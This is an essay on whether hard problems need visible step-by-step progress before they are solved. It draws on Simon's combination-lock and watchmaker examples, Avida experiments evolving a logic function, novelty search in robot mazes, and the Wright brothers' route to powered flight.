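# Whether Hard Problems Need Steady Progress Before They Are Solved

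## The claim and how a case can test it

The steady-progress claim is that people solve a large, hard problem only if some process first advances step by step towards its solution. It has no single founding text, but versions of it appear in the psychology of creativity, in essays on how to do research and in arguments about technological risk. Some people use it to predict that a risk will stay unsolved if nobody can point to a process that is closing in on a solution. One risk they have in mind is a failure of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Whether the prediction holds depends on which version of the claim is true, and each version needs different evidence.

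| Version | What it holds | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Nobody solves a large, hard problem unless steady progress comes first | One well-documented solution without it |
| Usual | Steady progress comes before most such solutions | A fair count in which most solutions lacked it |
| Sufficient | Steady progress, if it goes on, ends in a solution | Work that advanced for years and then stalled short of the goal |
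| Visible beforehand | Informed people can recognise the progress before anyone knows the solution | A solution whose forerunners looked unimportant at the time |

The prediction about unsolved risks needs both the first version of the claim, that steady progress is necessary, and the last, that people can recognise it at the time. If people can recognise it only afterwards, a problem that seems stuck may be close to its solution, and how the field looks today is poor evidence either way. The "usual" version supports only a judgement about what is likely, and a few famous cases cannot confirm it, because famous problems are not a fair sample of hard ones. Sufficiency matters to people who argue that a solution will come because work is going well.

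### Attempts, feedback and kept gains

Steady progress needs a mechanism of progress, which is a repeatable process that produces attempts, separates better attempts from worse ones, and keeps the improvements. The psychologist Donald Campbell described such a process in 1960 as "blind variation and selective retention", and meant it to cover creative thought as well as biological evolution. Cziko's *Universal Selection Theory*, a chapter of the book *Without Miracles*, explains Campbell's idea with household examples that illustrate the three parts well.

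Someone trying ten keys on a locked door can make ten attempts. If none of the keys fits, the search is over unless they can cut new ones.

Feedback is information about how well an attempt worked that arrives in time to change the next one. A farmer looking for the best amount of fertiliser gets feedback from every harvest. The yield rises as the farmer uses more, and when it starts to drop, the farmer uses less. The yield is also a progress measure, a quantity that shows how close an attempt is to the solution before the solution is found. A thief guessing the PIN for a stolen bank card has no such measure, because each wrong guess rules out only one of 10,000 numbers and gives no hint about which to try next.

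Keeping gains is easy to overlook. A gardener who saves seed from the plants with the biggest tomatoes starts each spring from last year's best. A neighbour who buys the same packet every year may get one excellent plant by luck, but starts the next spring with the same kind of seed as before.

A search can have all three parts and still fail. Cziko imagines a drug for high blood pressure that helps somewhat at a low dose, hardly at all at middling doses and most at a high dose. A doctor who starts at the low dose and adjusts it in small steps will find that each increase makes the drug less effective, and will settle for the low dose. The patient's blood pressure is then a misleading measure, because following its improvements does not lead to the best dose. This is a difficulty for the "sufficient" version of the claim.

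### Slow work at the edges, or rare insights

The fullest popular case for the steady-progress claim is Luke Muehlhauser's 2011 essay *Hack Away at the Edges*. It begins with the Polymath Project, an experiment that the mathematician Tim Gowers started in January 2009 by posting a hard unsolved problem on his blog and inviting anyone to help. Nobody commented for seven hours. Then another mathematician, Jozsef Solymosi, suggested an easier variation that he thought might help with the original, and others joined in. Over 37 days, 27 people wrote 800 mathematical comments, many of them mistaken. Gowers then announced that he was confident they had solved a harder problem that included his own as a special case.

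Muehlhauser thinks intellectual progress generally happens as dozens of people build on earlier ideas, take wrong turns and slowly get closer to the solution until one of them reaches it. He invites the reader to pick any supposed "sudden breakthrough" and read a history devoted to it, which he says will show the same messy progress, only slower. Thomas Edison, for instance, built on the work of 22 earlier inventors and needed hundreds of adjustments to make his light bulb work well.

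The word "any" makes this sound like the "necessary" version, but Muehlhauser also writes that hacking away "isn't the only way to solve hard problems", which is closer to the "usual" version. Messy progress is also not quite the same as steady progress, since a field can spend years on wrong turns and discarded ideas without getting closer to a solution by any measure.

One reader of the essay, who had taken part in the Polymath Project, agreed with the conclusion but thought the project was a bad example because Gowers and his fellow Fields medallist Terence Tao had sustained it. The reader added that Gowers had contributed more of its numbered comments than anyone else, and that later Polymath projects struggled to finish without such a central figure. Another reply to Muehlhauser concerns sufficiency. When a problem seems impossibly hard, funding and hiring may reward work that only resembles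 research, and the field can grow for years without getting closer to a solution.

*How can we increase the frequency of rare insights?* takes the opposing view that progress in many fields comes mainly from sudden, unpredictable insights, with long stretches of no progress in between. Whether a problem needs insight or incremental work is separate from how hard it is. Algebra homework is easy and incremental, geometry homework is easy but requires seeing the trick, building machine-learning models is hard and incremental, and proving new theorems is hard and needs insight. Most real work requires both incremental progress and insight. Andrew Wiles had to work through a 200-page proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and also needed flashes of insight to bridge its gaps. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled that he struggled with the theory of liquid helium for two years and then "suddenly saw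 everything". He looked for the conditions that bring on such moments and found no pattern.

The same essay borrows a theoretical argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The P versus NP question asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If it cannot, then finding a solution is sometimes far harder than recognising one, and creative leaps have a value that no routine can replace. This weakens the steady-progress claim less than it may seem to, because being able to check a finished answer is different from being able to measure progress towards one. The bank thief can only check a finished answer, whereas the farmer can measure progress throughout.

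The two camps can largely agree on the facts of Feynman's two years and still describe them differently. Muehlhauser would see them as a slow approach to the solution. On the rare-insight view, they were a long period of no progress followed by a sudden insight. The story alone doesn't show which description is right.

In *Intuitions about solving hard problems*, Richard Ngo (2022) proposes a rule of thumb that someone who has made an important breakthrough should be able to explain its key insight in a compelling way. Listeners may doubt that the idea is true, but they should readily agree that it is the type of idea that would be a big insight if it were. Einstein's claim that time is relative passes this test easily, and Ngo thinks the central ideas of Darwin, Newton and Shannon do too. He also gives counterexamples. Turing's machines could have looked like a complicated mess before Turing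 proved anything with them, and physicists at first regarded quantisation as a hack to make the equations work. If Ngo is right, many partial results are only weak evidence that a hard scientific problem is about to be solved, unless they include an insight of this kind.

Two replies to Ngo matter for any test of the steady-progress claim. A commenter called adamShimi predicted that most great insights build on earlier work that looked clumsy or wrong and was later forgotten, and that the insight itself often becomes compelling only once people work within the theory it led to. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, objected that the rule fits science but not engineering. He wrote that people solved the hard problem of spaceflight by improving and combining many components, without any special insight. Ngo answered adamShimi that the insights Ngo meant took months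 or years of further work to become mature theories, and in Darwin's case decades. So the steady work may come after the insight. Anyone who examines a case therefore has to decide first whether the solution is the idea or the finished theory, because that determines whether the later work counts as progress before the solution.

### The hindsight objection

Once a solution exists, almost any earlier work can look like a step towards it. A historian who knows which ideas the solution used can pick them out of everything else people were doing and put them in order. If that were enough to establish steady progress, the claim would be true by definition and no case could fail the test.

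Campbell's theory already has this problem. He wrote that gaining knowledge "of necessity" involves fumbling in the dark, and Cziko concedes that, put like that, the theory resembles the statement that a bachelor is an unmarried man. Cziko thinks a testable version exists and looks for exceptions. In one example, a locksmith pushes a blank key into a lock and files it where the lock leaves marks, making it fit without trying other keys. Cziko accepts the example but adds that any such method, if it can generate new complexity, must itself have come from earlier trial and selection, which lets the theory accommodate every exception.

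The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton accepts the conclusion openly. Simonton (2021), in *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, gives every candidate idea three numbers between 0 and 1: *p*, the initial probability that the person comes up with it; *u*, how useful it turns out to be; and *v*, how much the person already knows about its usefulness. The idea's creativity *c* and its "sightedness" *s*, the opposite of blindness, are then

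*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

*s* = *p* × *u* × *v*

An unlikely, useful and surprising idea, with *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.1, has a creativity of 0.729 and a sightedness of 0.009. As *c* approaches 1, *p* and *v* must approach 0, and so must *s*. Highly creative ideas are therefore nearly blind by arithmetic alone, and Simonton's *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022) presents the whole theory as a corollary of the definition of creativity. The formulas don't determine how often blind ideas succeed, because a useless idea has a creativity of 0 however blind it was. Simonton rightly leaves that to observation. Because the result follows from definitions, no historical case can refute it, and it gives no information about whether an open problem will stay open.

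Patent offices regularly face the hindsight objection because they can grant a patent only for something that was not obvious beforehand. The European Patent Office (EPO) warns its examiners in *"Ex post facto" analysis* that once someone has formulated a new idea, others can often show how to reach it "by a series of apparently easy steps". Examiners must therefore picture the field as it stood before the invention.

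It is hard to judge how obvious a solution was once you know it. The law professor Gregory Mandel gave mock jurors an account of a field, its existing products and the problem an inventor faced. Half of them also read a sentence revealing the invention. *A Nonobvious Comparison* (2016) reports that, for a baseball training product, 71% of those who knew the solution judged the invention obvious, against 34% of those who did not. For a fishing lure, the figures were 54% and 23%. In *Patently Non-Obvious* (2006), Mandel found that jury instructions describing this bias and telling people to avoid it did not reduce its effect. These were lay people judging small inventions, and experts on the history of a field may do better. However, Mandel's later comparison of patent tribunals gave only tentative support to the idea that technical training helps slightly.

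Scholars make the same mistake with larger subjects. Political scientists had long credited the Ghent system, in which trade unions run unemployment insurance, with raising union membership. *Reading History Forward* recounts that Rasmussen and Pontusson (2017) extended the data back to 1900, found no such effect, and traced the difference to state subsidies that grew after 1945. Researchers who work backwards from the outcome tend to overlook such rival causes, and their explanations become too deterministic.

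### The rule and the four questions

The remedy is to count only visible progress, meaning progress that people could recognise before the solution. Trying to avoid hindsight bias does little to reduce it, so the evidence has to come from the period itself: measurements, forecasts, and what informed people wrote about how far they had got. This rule will miss some real progress, including the discarded scaffolding that adamShimi describes, but anyone who judges an open problem today has only this kind of evidence. If defenders of the claim appeal to hidden progress in past cases, they can no longer infer much from an apparent lack of progress in a present one.

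Four questions apply to each case:

1. Was there a progress measure? Money spent and papers published do not qualify, because they rise whether or not anyone gets nearer.
2. Was there feedback, early enough to change the next attempt?
3. Did people keep the gains, so that later attempts started from the best earlier ones?
4. Did the solution follow the trend, or was it a jump, an advance far larger than the earlier trend would predict?

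The answers to these questions can differ within a single case. In the Polymath Project, feedback came within minutes and the blog preserved every gain. Solymosi's easier variation arguably counts as visible progress, since he proposed it as a possible way in before anyone had the answer. But the project had no measure of progress. The number of comments grew during wrong turns as well as right ones, and the "gradual dawning of insight" in Muehlhauser's source, a book by Michael Nielsen, is what a reader sees in the comments afterwards. Without a measure there is no trend line, so the answer to the fourth question has to rest on what the participants expected at the time. A record of 800 comments is more likely to contain those expectations than most histories are.

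## Why small steps help: a combination lock and two experiments with evolving programs

The Polymath Project did without a progress measure, but its participants were mathematicians who could discard many bad ideas without trying them. For someone who has to search blindly, a progress measure can make an otherwise impossible task easy. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the social scientist Herbert Simon calculated how large the difference can be.

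Simon imagined a safe whose lock has ten dials with 100 positions each. That makes 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, possible combinations, and a burglar trying them blindly will have to go through half of them on average. At one combination a second, this takes about 1.6 trillion years. But if the lock is faulty and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct position, the burglar can solve it one dial at a time. Each dial takes about 50 tries, so the whole lock takes about 500, or about eight minutes at the same rate.

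The size of the steps greatly affects how long the search takes. If the lock clicked only when two neighbouring dials were both right, the burglar would have five pairs to solve, each with 10,000 settings, which would take about 25,000 tries, or seven hours. If it clicked only when five dials were right, there would be two blocks with ten billion settings each, and the job would take more than 300 years. A single sign of success halfway through a hard search therefore shortens it enormously, but not nearly enough to make it practical.

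The trick also depends on the dials being independent. If the right position for one dial changed with the positions of the other nine, a click would be of little use once the burglar turned another dial. Simon thought that many natural and social systems are "nearly decomposable", meaning their parts affect one another only weakly, so people can study or change one part at a time.

### Two watchmakers

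The clicks would not help the burglar if the dials kept slipping back to zero. Simon used a second story to show what happens when progress is lost. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora first builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of these into a larger unit, and finally joins ten larger units into a watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies instead of one, but when the phone rings he loses only his work on the unit he is putting together.

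Let *p* be the chance that the phone rings while a watchmaker is adding a part. To finish an assembly of *n* parts that falls apart at every interruption, he must add, on average,

((1 − *p*)^(−*n*) − 1) / *p*

parts, including all those he has to add again. With *p* = 0.01, Hora needs 10.6 for each assembly of ten and about 1,170 for a watch. Tempus needs 2.3 million, roughly 2,000 times as many. Simon's own quick estimate was 4,000 times. It is too high because it counts each of Hora's attempts as five parts' work, when nine out of ten of them run to the full ten.

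The advantage depends heavily on *p*. If the phone rings only once in 1,000 parts, Tempus takes only 1.5 times as long as Hora. Keeping gains matters little when someone can usually finish the job without a setback, but it decides the outcome when the job is much longer than the typical gap between setbacks.

Both watchmakers know where every part goes, so neither has to search. Simon noted in a footnote that their story is therefore a conservative estimate of how much small steps can save, while the safe may overestimate it. He then connected the two stories by writing that, in problem solving, a partial result people can recognise as progress plays the same role as Hora's stable unit. Someone looking for a proof transforms known statements into new ones and pursues only those that look closer to the theorem.

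In the safe, recognising progress takes no effort, because every correct position clicks and no wrong one does. In *Problem Solving*, a section of the book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, described what he called the progress principle: people can greatly shorten an exhaustive search if they have some way to detect progress, just as a person can climb an unfamiliar hill in the dark by feeling for the steepest way up. But Minsky added that for a hard problem, recognising progress may be almost as difficult as finding the solution. The climber may also get stuck on a minor peak, and Minsky knew of no foolproof way to prevent that.

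So a search can go wrong if it gets no feedback on its intermediate steps, or if the feedback rewards the wrong steps. Researchers have deliberately produced both failures in evolving computer programs.

### Programs that evolved a logic function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida, software in which short computer programs, which biologists call digital organisms, copy themselves imperfectly and compete for the processing time they need to make more copies. Each population began with 3,600 identical programs of 50 instructions, of which 15 did the copying and 35 did nothing.

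A program could get extra processing time, and so multiply faster, by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The rewards rose with difficulty, from doubling a program's speed for the simplest functions to multiplying it by 32 for the hardest, EQU. EQU compares two strings and outputs a 1 wherever they agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The programs had only one built-in logic operation, and EQU requires at least five uses of it, coordinated with instructions that move the data around. The shortest EQU program the researchers managed to write had 19 instructions.

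Programs got no partial credit for EQU, so one that got 31 of the 32 digits right earned nothing for it. Any signs of progress, like the clicks of the lock, had to come from the eight simpler functions.

When the researchers rewarded all nine functions, 23 of 50 populations evolved EQU. When they rewarded only EQU, none of 50 did, although these populations tried more different programs on average (21.5 million against 12.2 million). Programs needed some simpler functions to build on. The researchers also withdrew the reward for each simpler function, and for each pair of them, in turn. EQU still evolved in 124 of 360 populations, and at least once in every case, so no particular simpler function was essential.

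EQU may still be reachable without rewarded steps, even though none of the 50 EQU-only populations evolved it. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and a much longer run might succeed. Programs in the EQU-only populations also tended to shrink, whereas those in the other populations usually grew before EQU appeared. Some of the benefit of the simpler rewards may therefore have come from favouring programs with more room for new instructions.

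A more basic objection is that the researchers "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that programs could build from simpler, useful ones. Lenski and colleagues raised this objection themselves and answered that evolutionary theory requires complex functions to be built this way. That is a fair answer for biology, but it limits what the experiment can tell us about other hard problems, because the researchers made sure that useful intermediate steps existed, and an unsolved problem may not have them.

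### Steps that looked like setbacks

Because Avida records every ancestor, the researchers could trace the exact route to EQU. In principle 16 mutations would have been enough, but the actual routes took between 51 and 721 steps. In the population they examined most closely, EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 helped the program, 48 made no difference and 18 harmed it.

One of the harmful mutations destroyed a simpler function and cut the program's fitness, meaning its expected rate of reproduction, by more than half. The next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers undid the harmful mutation, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on it. They found the same dependence on an immediately preceding harmful mutation in three of the 23 successful populations.

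The biologist Nick Barton and the language researcher Willem Zuidema found this less surprising than it looks. In a commentary, Barton and Zuidema (2003), in *Evolution*, gave a simple estimate of how often it should happen. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate *μ*₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction *s*. Its descendants survive for about 1/*s* generations, and during that time a second mutation that rescues them arises at rate *μ*₂. Successful pairs then appear at a rate of about

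*μ*₁ × *μ*₂ / *s*

compared with *μ*₁ for a single helpful mutation. Avida miscopied one instruction in 400. At that rate, a pair whose first half cuts fitness by 50% is about 200 times rarer than a single helpful mutation, which is rare but within reach. If mutations were a thousand times less common, it would be 200,000 times rarer. Most living things mutate at far lower rates than Avida's programs, so Barton and Zuidema doubted that such pairs would matter as much in nature.

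In Avida, though, harmful mutations clearly do matter. In *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones in adaptive evolution*, Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) prevented harmful mutations in some populations and allowed them in others. The unrestricted populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations let them cross fitness valleys they could not otherwise cross. Covert later wrote that it is impossible to predict which harmful mutation will turn out to help.

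An observer who tested only for EQU would have recorded a long run of failures and then a sudden success, which in 19 of the 23 populations came from a single mutation. Counting the simpler functions would have given much better warning, because the immediate parents of the first programs to perform EQU already performed between four and eight of those functions, with a median of seven. But the observer would have seen that count as progress towards EQU only if they already suspected that EQU builds on the simpler functions.

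### A maze in which the direct route fails

The simpler functions in Avida were useful in themselves, and most of them led roughly toward the solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, studied a case where a reasonable measure of progress leads the search away from the solution. They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense the distance to nearby walls and the direction of the goal, and it had a fixed time to reach the goal.

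In one version of the experiment, the networks that reproduced were those whose robots finished nearest to the goal. In the other, called novelty search, the goal played no part in selection. The networks that reproduced were those whose robots finished somewhere new. To score a robot, the researchers took the place where it stopped, *x*, and calculated its average distance from the *k* nearest places where other robots had stopped:

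*ρ*(*x*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*x*, *μ*₁) + … + dist(*x*, *μ*ₖ)]

The comparison included the current population and an archive of earlier robots that had been unusual when they appeared. The two versions were otherwise the same. As a check, a third version chose parents at random.

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze with two outer walls removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finishing near the goal | 40 of 40 runs solved | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
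| Finishing somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | – |

On the medium maze, nearness to the goal was a useful guide, and rewarding it always led to a solution. Novelty search also always succeeded, and was about three times faster. On the hard maze, rewarding nearness worked no better than choosing at random, while novelty search almost always succeeded.

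This happens because the maze's dead ends run towards the goal and stop just short of it, while the route that gets through first leads away. Robots are scored by their straight-line distance to the goal, so one at the end of a dead end scores well, and small changes to its network only make the score worse. A robot that has started along the right route scores badly, so its network leaves few descendants. Distance is a misleading measure in this maze, as blood pressure was for the doctor in Cziko's example. Similarly, if a safe clicked at the wrong numbers, a burglar would do better to ignore the clicks than to follow them.

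Distance along the corridors is a better measure, because it falls steadily all the way to the goal. A search that rewarded reducing it would not get stuck in dead ends. But to calculate it, someone must already know which corridors lead through. This is a concrete example of Minsky's limit, since a person who knows that has more or less solved the maze.

Another of Lehman and Stanley's tests shows how much information the distance score discards. They kept novelty search but defined "new" as a distance from the goal that no robot had scored before, so two places on opposite sides of the maze counted as the same if they were equally far from the goal. Success fell to 11 of 40 runs. Blurring the robots' positions did far less damage. With the maze divided into only 16 squares, the search still solved the maze, although it took about three times as long.

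They found the same pattern outside mazes, when they evolved controllers for a simulated two-legged robot. Robots evolved by rewarding distance walked covered an average of 2.9 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 4.0 metres for those evolved by novelty search. A robot that lurches forward and falls can travel further than one that begins to swing its legs rhythmically but falls at once. Rewarding distance therefore favours lurching, even though walking requires a rhythmic swing.

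### How far the case against objectives goes

Novelty search has limits, so its success doesn't mean that people should stop aiming at what they want. Lehman and Stanley explicitly reject the reading that it is "better". When they removed two outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could always finish somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. The walls had helped by leaving the robots few new places to go except along the corridors. The researchers had also chosen to measure novelty by a robot's final position, which already reflects an idea of what the task is about.

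Later work has mostly combined the two approaches. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a survey, reports that novelty alone does no better than the usual measures on tasks with very many possible situations and actions, so researchers use it alongside them. *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) describes a common way of adding a novelty score to the ordinary score and selecting on the sum.

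In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023) reply that the problem is scoring each robot with a single number. They kept the goal of a similar maze but scored each robot separately for its progress in each region. To choose a parent, their method put these scores in random order, kept only the robots that did best on the first score, then only the best of those on the next, and so on. A robot that excelled in one remote corner could therefore have descendants even if its total was poor. On this maze, the method found the best solution faster than a well-known rival that deliberately preserves variety. The paper also gives an example of how a total can mislead. A knight's tour takes the knight to every square of a chessboard exactly once. A route that covers 63 of the 64 squares looks almost finished, but the complete tour may be so different that the near miss hardly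 helps in finding it.

Something similar happens to AI systems that rewrite their own code. In *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), coding agents modify themselves and take a test after each change, and an archive keeps every version found as a possible starting point. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026) reports a mismatch between how well such an agent does on coding tests and how much its descendants can improve, and proposes judging an agent by its descendants' scores instead. Those scores are a better guide to an agent's promise, but they take time to collect because the descendants have to exist first.

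Together with the Avida results, these experiments support the claim that hard problems need intermediate steps, but weaken the claim that those steps must get visibly closer to the goal. EQU never evolved without rewards for simpler functions, and the successful maze searches built on earlier robots. Novelty search has a complete mechanism of progress, since it produces attempts, compares them and keeps the unusual ones, but it doesn't measure how near they are to the goal. The steps that led to success were rewarded because they were useful in themselves or because they were new, and some of them looked like setbacks. An observer who judged the maze robots by nearness to the goal would have preferred the ones in dead ends.

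### What human researchers can do that the programs could not

Unlike evolving programs, people often understand why one attempt did better than another, and this changes which steps they can take. Simon listed previous experience as a source of guidance separate from feedback. Someone who has solved a similar problem can try the same approach again and skip most of the search. Minsky recommended splitting a hard problem into simpler ones, so that solving each one signals progress, as a click does on a combination lock.

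The economist Richard Nelson (2005) goes further in *Bounded Rationality, Cognitive Maps, and Trial and Error Learning*. He argues that the theory a searcher holds determines which attempts count as close together, and whether results change smoothly between them or have many false peaks. Suppose a chemist wants to replace one element in a molecule. Trying the elements in order of weight will give erratic results. If the chemist instead tries heavier elements whose outer electrons have the same arrangement, the results may change smoothly, and small steps start to work, even though the molecule is the same. Researchers can therefore replace a misleading measure of progress in one decade with a useful one in the next, without having come visibly closer to the solution in between.

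Researchers also need theory when they can make only a few attempts. Each run of the hard maze allowed up to 250,000 trials, and each Avida population tested millions of programs. A laboratory that can run only a few dozen experiments a year can't use a method that needs that many attempts, however reliable it is. Its researchers have to use theory to rule out most possibilities in advance, and if the theory is wrong, they may rule out the right one.

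A wrong theory can be useful for a long time. Nelson recalls that in the 18th and early 19th centuries many physicians blamed epidemics on foul-smelling air. Cleaning up city streets for this reason did help prevent disease, so a city's smell was a fair progress measure for a while. But cholera spreads through contaminated water and malaria through mosquitoes. Once microscopes and careful experiments had helped persuade physicians of the germ theory, they could aim their efforts much more precisely, at the water supply for cholera and at mosquitoes for malaria.

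## Powered flight

Wilbur and Orville Wright were in this position when they took up flying in 1899. They could build only about one glider a year, and some of their initial data was wrong. They still flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903 and had a practical one by the autumn of 1905. Few inventions fit the steady-progress claim so well, although the claim describes the brothers much better than their field.

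*The Invention of the Airplane* (Bradshaw and Lienert, 1991) compared the longest flights of 85 gliders and powered machines from the century before 1909. Of the 39 machines that inventors other than the Wrights tested up to 1906, only four flew further than 300 feet. *Invention and Artificial Intelligence* (Bradshaw, 2005) fitted a trend line to the other inventors' flights and found that it sloped slightly downwards. The Wrights' machines improved quickly over the few years the brothers worked on them.

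Most inventors built a complete machine, tried to fly it, and then altered it or gave up. They could measure progress by the distance flown, but this gave them poor feedback. If a glider covered 80 feet, its maker couldn't tell how much was due to the wings, the tail, the pilot or the wind. In 1896 Octave Chanute, an engineer who later befriended the Wrights, kept rearranging six pairs of movable wings on one glider until it flew 82 feet. He then added another surface on top and reached 188 feet. Bradshaw and Lienert count nearly 13 million possible designs from nine features, such as the number and shape of the wings, and very few of them could fly.

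### Lift, control and power

In a 1901 lecture, which appears in Wright and Wright's *The Early History of the Airplane*, Wilbur Wright divided the problem of flight into three parts: making wings that hold a machine up, driving it through the air, and balancing and steering it. He thought inventors had partly solved the first two. In 1893 a machine weighing 8,000 pounds had lifted itself, but it crashed because its operators couldn't balance or steer it.

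The brothers therefore began with control. In 1899 they built a kite five feet across and found that they could make it roll by twisting its wings. They could see immediately whether it tilted as they intended. They used wing twisting in every machine they built up to 1909.

Wilbur believed that flight remained unsolved mainly because nobody had practised enough. Otto Lilienthal, the German gliding pioneer who died in 1896, had spent only about five hours in the air in five years. The brothers hoped to practise for hours at a time by riding a glider tethered in the steady sea wind at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Their 1900 glider responded well to its controls but had too little lift to carry a man in ordinary winds. They managed about two minutes of free gliding that year.

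### The 1901 glider and the wind tunnel

For 1901 they nearly doubled the wing area, to 308 square feet, and copied the wing curve that Lilienthal had used for his tables of lift. The usual way to calculate lift in pounds was

*L* = *k* × *V*² × *S* × *C*

where *V* is the wind speed in miles per hour and *S* is the wing area in square feet. The Smeaton coefficient, *k*, gives the pressure of wind on a flat plate facing it, and *C* is Lilienthal's adjustment for a curved wing at a given angle. With the accepted *k* of 0.005, a 17-mile wind and a *C* of 0.545, the formula gives 243 pounds. That was just enough for the glider and its pilot, who together weighed 240. In practice, the same wind could not hold up even the empty glider, which weighed 100 pounds, at that angle.

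The glider flew 389 feet, and Chanute assured the brothers that they had outdone all their predecessors. But it produced barely a third of the lift they had calculated. On the way home, Wilbur told Orville that nobody would fly for fifty years.

That autumn they built a wind tunnel and balances to measure lift and drag on small model wings. They could now test about 50 wings in three weeks, each at a range of angles, instead of one glider a year. They also checked their measurements, including the odd result that wind pressed harder on a square plate at 30 degrees than at 45. If this was right, a weathervane with two plates set 80 degrees apart would swing until one plate stood at about 30 degrees to the wind and the other at about 50, instead of pointing straight into the wind. They built the vane, and it swung as predicted.

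The largest error was in *k*. According to NASA, the brothers settled on 0.0033, close to the modern value of 0.00326. This correction alone cuts the predicted lift from 243 pounds to about 160. Their wind gauge had also read nearly 15% too high, and correcting for that lowers the prediction to about 120. They also found that two wings stacked one above the other lift less than two separate wings. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission says Lilienthal's tables proved largely correct, but the curve of his wings was inefficient.

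The brothers designed their 1902 glider from the new data. In five weeks they made between 700 and 1,000 glides. By the commission's figures, the longest covered 622½ feet and lasted 26 seconds. Lilienthal had glided as far, but the brothers had also built a glider that performed as they had calculated and that its pilot could control in all three directions.

Separate tests had not revealed every fault. Twisting the wings increased the drag on one side, so that side slowed down and dropped when it should have risen. A fixed vertical tail made the glider "absolutely dangerous". The brothers eventually fixed the problem with a movable rudder that worked with the wing-twisting. The parts of a flying machine are only nearly independent, in Simon's sense, and some faults appear only when someone flies the whole machine.

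### Gliding as a cheap way to fail

Powered flight itself offers few small steps. Wilbur pointed out that a boat that does 40 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower will still do four with one horsepower. A flying machine that does 50 miles an hour with 1,000 horsepower can't stay up below 25, and needs at least 500 horsepower to reach even that speed. He thought people had solved travel by land and water earlier because they could "begin with small achievements". Gliding made small achievements possible in the air too, because a glider could fly down a hill without an engine.

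Gliding had killed both Lilienthal and the British pioneer Percy Pilcher. The Wrights reduced the danger by testing their machines as unmanned kites, gliding over sand and staying low at first. When they landed on one wing, the wing crumpled and absorbed the shock. They spent only what they could afford for a hobby, and after most failures they could soon try again.

The Wright brothers added an engine only after they had a glider they could control. They and their mechanic built a motor that gave about 12 horsepower. The brothers treated the propellers as rotating wings and designed them from the wind-tunnel data. The propellers turned 66% of the motor's power into useful work, about a third more than earlier inventors had managed.

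On 14 December 1903 Wilbur climbed too steeply on take-off, stalled and came down after three and a half seconds. The brothers spent two days on repairs. On 17 December they made four flights from level ground. The first lasted 12 seconds and covered 120 feet, and the last lasted 59 seconds and covered 852. Instruments on board recorded the time, the distance through the air and the turns of the propellers, so the brothers could check each flight against their calculations.

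The Wright brothers did not yet have a practical aeroplane. In 1904 the machine sometimes tipped over in a turn whatever the pilot did, and in 1905 a similar fault drove it into a tree. They overcame this problem at the end of September 1905, and their flights quickly grew longer.

| Machine | Longest flight |
|---|---|
| 1900 glider, steadied by helpers running alongside | about 400 feet |
| 1901 glider | 389 feet |
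| 1902 glider | 622½ feet |
| 1903 powered machine | 852 feet |
| 1905 powered machine | 24 miles |

These distances are only roughly comparable, because the gliders flew downhill and the 1903 machine flew into a strong wind. Its first flight of 120 feet over the ground was equivalent to 540 feet in calm air. Bradshaw finds that the 1903 machine fits the trend of the gliders before it and the powered machines after it, so the first powered flight was not a jump. The increase between 1903 and 1905 looks more like a jump, since the longest flight became about 150 times longer. The brothers' understanding of control improved gradually, but distance rose sharply once they had removed the last serious fault. If the practical aeroplane is the solution, earlier distances were little guide to how close the brothers were to it.

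### Langley's models and his full-size machine

Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, also made steady progress, but with unmanned models. In May 1896 Alexander Graham Bell watched one of Langley's steam-powered models fly for what he estimated was about a minute and a half, according to his account, reprinted in Smithsonian Magazine. Until then, no such model was known to have stayed up for even half a minute. In *The Langley Aerodrome* (1902), Langley explained that the models had to be so light that they were always close to breaking. Whenever one broke, his team found the weakest part and strengthened it.

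*Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight* (Langley and Manly, 1911) describes further trials in 1899, in which the team repeatedly launched two models. On several launches the model dropped into the river within seconds, usually with little damage. The team made progress by adjusting the models' balance until two of the flights lasted 46 and 63 seconds. The War Department gave Langley $50,000 to build a machine that could carry a man.

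The greatest success of Langley's team was its engine. In his introduction to Wright's *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (1901), Chanute recalled that engineers who looked into flight had seen the lack of a light motor as the great obstacle. In the mid-1880s the lightest steam motor weighed 60 pounds per horsepower. Langley's assistant Charles Manly built a petrol engine that weighed about 2.4 pounds per horsepower, but the Wrights flew with about a quarter of its power. Weight per horsepower was an easy measure of progress to follow, but it became misleading once engines were light enough, because a better engine did not improve control.

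Langley's full-size machine failed on 7 October 1903, when part of it caught on the launching gear and it plunged into the Potomac River. On 8 December, its rear wings and rudder collapsed during the second launch. The machine reared up and fell backwards into the water, and Manly, who was aboard, had to tear off his jacket and swim out from underneath. A tugboat crew then broke the wreck while towing it, and Manly could not be sure what had gone wrong. The second attempt had risked Manly's life and produced very little feedback.

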